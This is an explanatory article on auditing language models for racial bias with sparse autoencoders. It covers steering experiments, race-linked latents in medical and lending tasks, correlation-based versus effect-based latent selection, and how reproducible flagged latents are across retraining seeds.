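The researchers used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, to test whether the model still contained racial information that could affect decisions. At each layer, they measured activity at the final token, where the model makes its decision, and subtracted the average for White-name applications from the average for Black-name ones. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activity for individual applications.

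In a random sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 of the White-name applications. Adding 40 times the difference somewhere between layers 18 and 24 turned nearly all of those approvals into denials. The same change in early or late layers had little effect. Steering denied Black-name applications in the other direction, toward the White average, rarely produced approvals.

The difference between the two groups kept growing until just before the last layer, even though steering no longer worked there. To test whether this late difference was only noise, the researchers added the layer 46 difference at layer 24. Multiplied by ten, it reversed all 32 approvals. They conclude that the model amplifies the racial information while learning not to use it. But the layer 46 difference is also much larger than the one from layer 24, which may explain part of its greater effect.

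The average difference was about 1% as large as the activity for a typical application, so multiplying it by 40 makes a far bigger change than swapping one name for another. As a check, the researchers steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier produced a smaller change. A random change of equal size would have been a better comparison. The experiment shows that racial information in the model can alter decisions when someone amplifies it, but at its normal strength it made almost no difference.

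Two other models also approved the groups at similar rates while representing them differently internally. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the opposite of the result in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering disrupted the output before it could reliably change decisions.

### How a low count can miss racial information

The researchers offer two explanations for why the latents did not show what steering revealed. The information may be spread over many latents, or autoencoders with 16,000 latents may be too small to have a separate latent for this kind of information. They warn that audits of individual latents may give "a false sense of security."

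Another possible reason is that an autoencoder gains very little in training by representing the racial difference. If the difference is 1% of the size of the activity, leaving it out adds at most about 0.01% of the activity's squared size to the first term of the training formula.

A made-up example shows how much a count can miss if the first explanation is right. Suppose half the applicants are Black, and 100 latents each have a correlation of 0.08 with race but are otherwise unrelated to one another. At a cutoff of 0.1, the audit count is zero. But their sum has a correlation of about 0.63 with race, and guessing race from that sum would be right about 79% of the time.

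Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, avoided the problem by using directions in the models' activations instead of latents. They studied models that choose job applicants for interviews. When prompts included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black over White applicants and women over men, even though the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. The researchers found one direction that separated the racial groups and another that separated the genders, then moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint along each. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%.

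Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from a separate set of simple prompts rather than from the résumés. Their method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. They did not check whether they could have found the same information in individual latents, but a direction can combine any number of latents, so their method doesn't depend on a single latent representing race.

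Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found racial information spread over many neurons, the model's own internal units. They gave three models sentences from medical notes that hinted at race only through a patient's language or country, and asked for the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Neurons linked to Asian languages and countries were consistently active during these errors, while neurons linked to explicit words such as "Asian" were not. Yet reversing the neurons linked to explicit words corrected more of the errors.

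Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can make up for the loss of the language and country neurons. If so, spreading information about race across many units causes both kinds of mistake. Each unit may be too weakly linked to race to be counted, and a counted unit may have little effect because others perform the same function.

### A latent that links Black patients with violence

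Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a latent for race. They used hospital discharge summaries of Black and White patients and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each summary, they recorded the highest activity of every latent in a middle layer. They trained a model to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero.

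In both models, the latent with the largest weight responded to terms such as "African American". Alone, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. If one patient in ten were Black and the latent's activity followed a bell curve in each group, these AUCs would correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.24. An audit with a cutoff of 0.2 would then count the latent only in the larger model.

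The latent also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine. Ahsan and Wallace could see this because they examined the latents on medical text. Existing labels, which came from general text, were often misleading. For example, one latent labeled "vehicle repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. The mortgage study's judgment that its top latents had nothing to do with race may be open to the same kind of error.

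To test whether the latent affects the output, the researchers increased its activity while the models answered whether the patient in each of 500 hospital notes might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race. Doing the same with latents for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

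These effects came from deliberate steering, so they don't show how a patient's race affects the models in normal use. Ahsan and Wallace chose a steering strength that produced many "Yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. They also required the models to state the patient's race before answering, so steering may have changed the answers partly through the race the models had just written. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect because the researchers had to use latents from later layers. In the middle layers, the latents for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell".

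### Switching the latent off

Ahsan and Wallace next set the latent's activity to zero and asked the models to invent short case histories for three conditions. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Unchanged | Told to avoid stereotypes | Latent switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
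| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the latent worked better than an instruction in all three cases. The test favored switching it off, because the researchers chose conditions to which the latent responded strongly.

In more realistic tasks, the models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same conditions, or read a case and decided whether to offer pain medication. Each case appeared twice, with only the patient's race changed. In four of the five tests, the odds of a "Yes" were between 16% and 67% higher for Black patients. In the fifth, which tested the larger model on pain medication, they were 18% lower.

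The researchers switched off every latent in the middle layer they had identified as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The models' overall preference for "Yes" or "No" changed by 0.01% to 2.9%. The gap between Black and White patients, which that figure does not measure, narrowed slightly in two of the five tests. For fibroids, the odds for Black patients went from 67% higher than for White patients to about 58% higher, and for high blood pressure in pregnancy from 20% to about 16% higher. The other three gaps did not change. Switching off race latents in five layers at once was no more effective.

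A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is relatively localized in simple tasks but mixed with medical concepts in complex ones. The tasks also differ in whether the model has to choose a race. It does when it invents a patient, and a latent for race can influence that choice directly. In the realistic tasks, the patient's race is already in the notes, and the model has to answer a question about something else.

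### Choosing latents by correlation or by effect

The clinical study selected latents for their link to race. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) compared this approach with selecting latents for their effect on the output. They asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to assign a race, gender or education level to each of 41 occupations, and a race or gender to each of 400 first names.

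For the first approach, they calculated the correlation between each latent's activity and the label that the model gave. For the second, they estimated

effect = log p(label), with the latent active − log p(label), with the latent set to zero

where p(label) is the probability of the label's first token. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small internal changes. They then switched off the top 100 latents in each layer under one approach or the other.

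The table shows how much the bias in the occupation answers changed, and negative numbers mean less bias. For race and gender, the researchers measured how far the answers were from assigning each group equally often. For education, they compared the answers with US labor statistics.

| Type of bias | Task used to choose latents | Chosen by effect | Chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Names | −34.2% | +23.6% |
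| Race | Occupations | −23.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender | Names | −6.1% | −4.4% |
| Gender | Occupations | −3.5% | +0.6% |
| Education | Occupations | +75.5% | −30.7% |

For race, switching off the correlated latents made the bias worse. Switching off the influential latents reduced the bias by up to a third, and the model could still identify the race associated with a name 92.9% of the time, down from 94.9%. The influential latents that Shan and Mueller examined responded to dates, numbers, computer code and technical language. An audit of latents with racial meanings would probably leave them out.

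Choosing latents by effect isn't always better. In the case of education, without the influential latents, the model lost necessary distinctions and tended to assign every occupation a bachelor's degree. It had previously assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but now it always assigned them a bachelor's.

When Shan and Mueller switched off only the latents that both approaches had selected from the race and name task, racial bias nearly doubled. Choosing latents that appear on both lists requires both association and influence, as does the two-cutoff test for crime-prediction models. These requirements can identify latents worth examining, but they don't guarantee that removing them will help.

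The results for race also depended on the wording of the task. When the model had to write the race before the occupation instead of after it, switching off latents increased racial bias whichever approach the researchers used. For gender, the choice of approach mattered less. In a separate test, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in 240 sentences that contradicted gender stereotypes about jobs. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with the influential latents switched off and to 78.6% with the correlated ones switched off.

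### What a correlation can say about an intervention

Latents that respond strongly to a word often have little effect on the model's output. Arad and colleagues measured whether each latent responds to certain words in the input and whether amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce the words associated with it. Few latents scored highly on both measures. One responded reliably to the word "primary", but amplifying it did not lead the model to write about that subject. Another scored zero for input response, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

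Latents in early layers mostly reflected the input, and those in later layers mostly affected the output. An auditor who examines only early layers may therefore find latents that respond to racial terms but have little direct influence on the model's output.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a correlation can't show whether a feature affects a model's output. In its simplest example, two internal quantities always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, yet changing it alone has no effect. Running the model on ordinary texts can't reveal this, because the two quantities never differ. Finding out requires changing one while holding the other fixed, or examining the model's calculations.

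Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Correlations and similar scores do not determine the size or direction of an intervention's effect unless the data already cover the kind of change the intervention makes, or one can assume more about how the model works. The scores they studied at least measure association with the model's answers, which a count of race-correlated latents does not.

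Researchers tested four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic, none of which concerned race. For one group of latents, a small change typically affected the output only 2.8% to 4.6% as much as the association implied. In one example, a model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

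Gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91% to 97% of the cases where switching it off had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on association. The association-based predictions did worse than the 50% expected from coin flips partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Association was measured only at the final token, where many latents were inactive, so the method predicted no change for them.

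Guo and colleagues still recommend correlations for finding candidates. An auditor with access to the model can then use gradients to estimate each candidate's effect. These estimates held up well when the researchers raised a latent's activity by up to its highest observed level, but most failed at five times that amount. To learn the effect of a very large change, an auditor has to make the change and see what the model does.

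## Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same model and text, with only a different random seed, produces a different set of latents. The number that correlate with race may stay about the same even if the flagged latents change, as with collinear inputs in a credit model. To check whether the flagged latents have changed, the auditor needs a way to decide when latents from two runs are the same.

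### Matching latents between runs

A latent's position in the list is no help, because an autoencoder works identically if someone shuffles its latents. Researchers compare the latents' decoder directions instead. For two directions u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| × |v|),

where |u| and |v| are their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two runs almost never produce exactly the same direction, so matching needs a cutoff of its own, separate from the audit's cutoff for correlation with race. Most studies use 0.7, which accepts directions up to about 46 degrees apart.

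The result can also depend on whether two latents from one run are allowed to match the same latent from the other. These are made-up cosine similarities between latents A, B and C from one run and X, Y and Z from another.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

If each latent is matched to its nearest counterpart, A and B both match X, and two of the three latents recur at a cutoff of 0.7. If no two latents can share a match, the pairing with the highest total is A with X, B with Y and C with Z, and only A recurs at that cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 would add C under either rule.

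The choice of rule seems to matter little with real autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got almost identical sets of matched latents. Chance matches are also rare at a cutoff of 0.7. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated all the directions from one run together, which destroys any real correspondence with the other run, and no latent then reached the cutoff.

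### The 21% and 30% figures

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents one to one between two runs, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, which determines when a latent becomes active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were.

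Sainsbury and colleagues trained three autoencoders with 3,072 latents each on their hospital-records model. They paired latents by decoder direction alone and counted those whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.7 across all pairs of runs. The share that met this threshold was 42% at the input layer, 21% in layer 6, and 20% at the last layer.

Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their 21% is lower than the 30% for Llama because their model is smaller and has a narrower vocabulary. But a latent must recur in three runs to count toward their figure, which is harder than recurring in two, as the Llama figure requires. If the same latents recur every time, their two-run share would also be 21%. If recurring in the second run and recurring in the third are independent, it would be about 46%, since 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.21. On the other hand, the clinical test uses only decoder directions, which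 makes it easier to pass.

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference either, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models and smaller autoencoders. They also found that longer training increased overlap, and the clinical autoencoders were trained fairly briefly, for 10,000 steps of 16 patients each. In both studies, most latents failed to recur under the test used, but these results don't show that the clinical model's latents are less reproducible than Llama's.

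### Why other studies report such different shares

Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70M for each of several values of k, the number of latents that can be active at once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. All cosines in the table must reach about 0.7.

| Study | Latents per run | Runs | What a latent must match | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
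| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 2 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 33,000 | 2 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Sainsbury and colleagues, layer 6 | 3,072 | 3 | Decoder, across all pairs of runs | 21% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | 8,192 | 3 | Decoder, in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | 8,192 | 3 | Decoder, in both other runs | 3% |
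| Gerasimov and colleagues, k = 64 | 16,384 | 96 | Decoder, in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |

The difference between 64% and 3% comes from a single training setting. At k = 256, about 69% of the latents never became active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% recurred. An auditor therefore can't use a recurrence rate measured on another autoencoder.

The share of latents with a match also depends on the matching cutoff. Lim and colleagues suspected that 0.7 was too strict at k = 256, so they compared latents with randomly chosen others and set the cutoff at the level that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded. The share with a match rose from 1–4% to 13–15%. At the lower settings of k it was 66–84%, so k = 256 was still much less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the cutoff reduced the share of stable latents in every type of autoencoder they tested but didn't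 change which types were more stable.

Dropping the cutoff makes a bigger difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% of latents also had both cosines above 0.7. With 50 million tokens instead of 5 million, these figures were 83% and 29%. Even when both pairings give the same partner, it may respond to something different. In another of the paper's autoencoders, a latent for the word "average" had a partner that responded to mathematical formatting and code.

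Some studies report an average similarity instead of the share of latents that recurred. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average of 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of latents recurred. In Lim and colleagues' main setting, the average was 0.79, but the share was 64%.

### Forty latents, then forty-two

Suppose an auditor flags 40 latents in one run and 42 in the next. If 21% of latents recur, only about eight of the first 40 are in the second set (0.21 × 40 = 8.4), even though the totals are nearly the same. Together, the two runs would have flagged about 74 different latents, 11% of them both times. A lender or hospital that switched off the first 40 would have dealt with only about eight of the 42 in the new autoencoder.

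This estimate assumes that flagged latents recur at the general rate, which may be too pessimistic. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. An audit based on correlation tends to flag frequently active latents, because a rarely active latent usually can't correlate strongly with race. Unstable latents also responded more often to fragments of words, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings. A latent for "African American" seems more like the stable kind, although none of these studies tested latents for race. If flagged latents recurred at a rate of 60%, the two sets would share 24 latents.

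The estimate also assumes that the auditor flags a recurring latent both times. Lim and colleagues found that the activity of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64. Suppose the same agreement holds after the auditor reduces a latent's activity on each text to one number, and the first latent has a correlation of 0.21 with race. If the part of the second latent's activity that the first doesn't share is unrelated to race, the second latent's correlation with race will be about 0.9 × 0.21, or 0.19, and an audit with a cutoff of 0.2 will flag only the first latent.

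A latent that doesn't recur may still represent something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in different runs covered much the same region of the model's activity, even though their directions differed. Two runs could therefore contain about the same amount of information about race but divide it among different latents. A model that predicts race from all the latents at once might then do equally well in both runs, which would be a useful check on an audit whose flagged latents keep changing.

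A convincing label doesn't show that a latent will recur when the autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the second run responded to short pieces of longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues even got high-scoring descriptions for latents of an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights.

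### Counts close to a cutoff

A count can change even when the seed stays the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) built a small artificial model in which the true features are known and trained autoencoders to recover 22 of them. A feature counted as recovered if some latent matched it with a cosine of at least 0.90. In July 2026, Bal reported that a deliberately poor autoencoder recovered 18 features on Linux and 19 on Windows with the same library version. The library's two builds round numbers differently in the last digit.

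Bal traces the difference to one feature with a cosine of 0.924, close to both the cutoff and the point at which its latent stops being active. Rounding alone can't move a cosine from 0.924 to below 0.90 after training, so the small differences presumably grew during training. Bal's good autoencoder recovered all 22 features in both environments. Bal now accepts a difference of one in the poor autoencoder's counts but requires other results to agree within 0.01%.

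A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that a latent responds to the feature it matches. Two of the good autoencoder's 22 matches had cosines above 0.999, yet those latents were never active when their features were present. Each pointed almost exactly opposite to its feature, and Bal's measure ignored the cosine's sign.

The total is more sensitive when more latents are borderline. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted "semantic" latents, which are linked to a coherent group of tokens, such as "ice", "frozen" and "cold". A latent qualified if its top tokens were spelled alike, the model represented them similarly, and the link was concentrated on a few tokens. None of these three measures had a natural cutoff.

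In January 2026 they reported the effect of moving all three cutoffs together from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a reference layer. The table gives the average share of latents per layer that passed, judged by the tokens that activate them.

| Cutoffs | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 48.8% | 44.9% | 12.5% |
| 50th percentile | 24.7% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
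| 75th percentile | 2.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

The smaller Gemma model has the largest share of semantic latents at the loosest cutoffs and the smallest at the strictest, so the cutoff alone can determine which model appears to have more. A race audit that compares two models by their totals has the same weakness.

The pattern across layers depended less on the cutoff. In Llama, latents tied to incoming tokens were concentrated in the early layers, and latents that push the model toward particular output tokens became more common in later layers. Liu and Deng ranked the layers by their share of semantic latents at each cutoff and compared the rankings with those at the 50th percentile. For latents judged by output tokens, the rank correlation never fell below 0.95, although the share in Gemma-2-2B fell from 50.4% to 9.9%. For latents judged by incoming tokens, the lowest correlation was 0.72.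 The sweep used one autoencoder per layer, so it tests the choice of cutoff but not the effect of retraining.

### Knockoffs: artificial copies that measure false flags

Shuffling the labels shows how many features an audit would flag by chance. Another approach, model-X knockoffs, adds an artificial copy of every feature. The copies have the same averages and correlations with other features as the originals, but the auditor generates them without using the group labels, so they contain no information about the group that the originals lack.

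The auditor trains one model to predict the label from originals and copies together, then gives each feature a score:

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its copy|.

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of scores at or below −t is therefore a good estimate of how many useless features score t or more. The auditor flags every feature that scores at least t, using the smallest t for which

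(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the share of false flags the auditor will accept. If 30 features score at least 0.2 and two score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 3/30, which just meets a limit of 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M. The label was the sentiment of a movie-review sentence, positive or negative, not race. With q at 10%, 129 of the 512 most active latents passed. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish that. A latent can also fail because the sample is too small or because another latent carries the same information. Two near-copies of a race latent might both correlate strongly with race and yet both fail, because neither adds much information beyond the other.

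The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the analysis, so more than 13 of these particular 129 flags could be false. The limit also depends on generating the copies correctly. Enkhbayar assumed that the latents' activity follows bell curves, which poorly describes latents that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also generated the random copies with only one seed, so another set of copies could give a different list.

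Knockoffs also work poorly when few latents are relevant. The ratio's numerator is always at least 1, so with q at 10% the method flags either no latents or at least ten. A model with five strong race latents would probably get a count of zero. And because the copies come from a single autoencoder, the method can't show whether the flagged latents would reappear after retraining.

### What an audit should publish

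A single total doesn't show how the cutoff and the seed affect the count. The auditor could instead train several autoencoders and publish a table like this one, which uses invented figures.

| Cutoff for correlation with race | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Flagged in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 131 | 118 | 140 | 24 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 3 |

At a cutoff of 0.15, the totals have a standard deviation of only 2.5, but just six latents appear in every run. Without the last column, the audit would look far more reproducible than it is. The auditor should also state the matching rule and repeat that column at other matching cutoffs, such as 0.5 and 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* is a 2026 example of fuller reporting. It gives the average similarity between runs, the share of latents with a match above 0.7, and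 the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely measure consistency between runs. Ghosh and colleagues recommend it whenever a study draws conclusions about individual latents, as an audit of race latents does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also reporting the number of matched pairs in which switching off either latent has the same effect on the model's output. That matters if the auditor plans to remove the flagged latents, because latents with similar directions may not have similar effects.

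Auditors may lack the budget for several training runs, and many rely on autoencoders that others have published. They could still estimate which latents are likely to recur in another run. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six measurements of a single run, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how similar a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same autoencoder. Latents with more similar neighbors recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The method must still be trained on several runs of some autoencoder, and it worked less well when they trained it on Pythia and applied it to GPT-2.

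Even several runs can overstate how consistently latents reappear if they all use the text in the same order, as they did in the studies by Lim, Gerasimov, and Paulo and their colleagues. Lim and colleagues think the shared order makes latents easier to match. An auditor who wants to know what an independent team would find should change the order of the text along with the seed.
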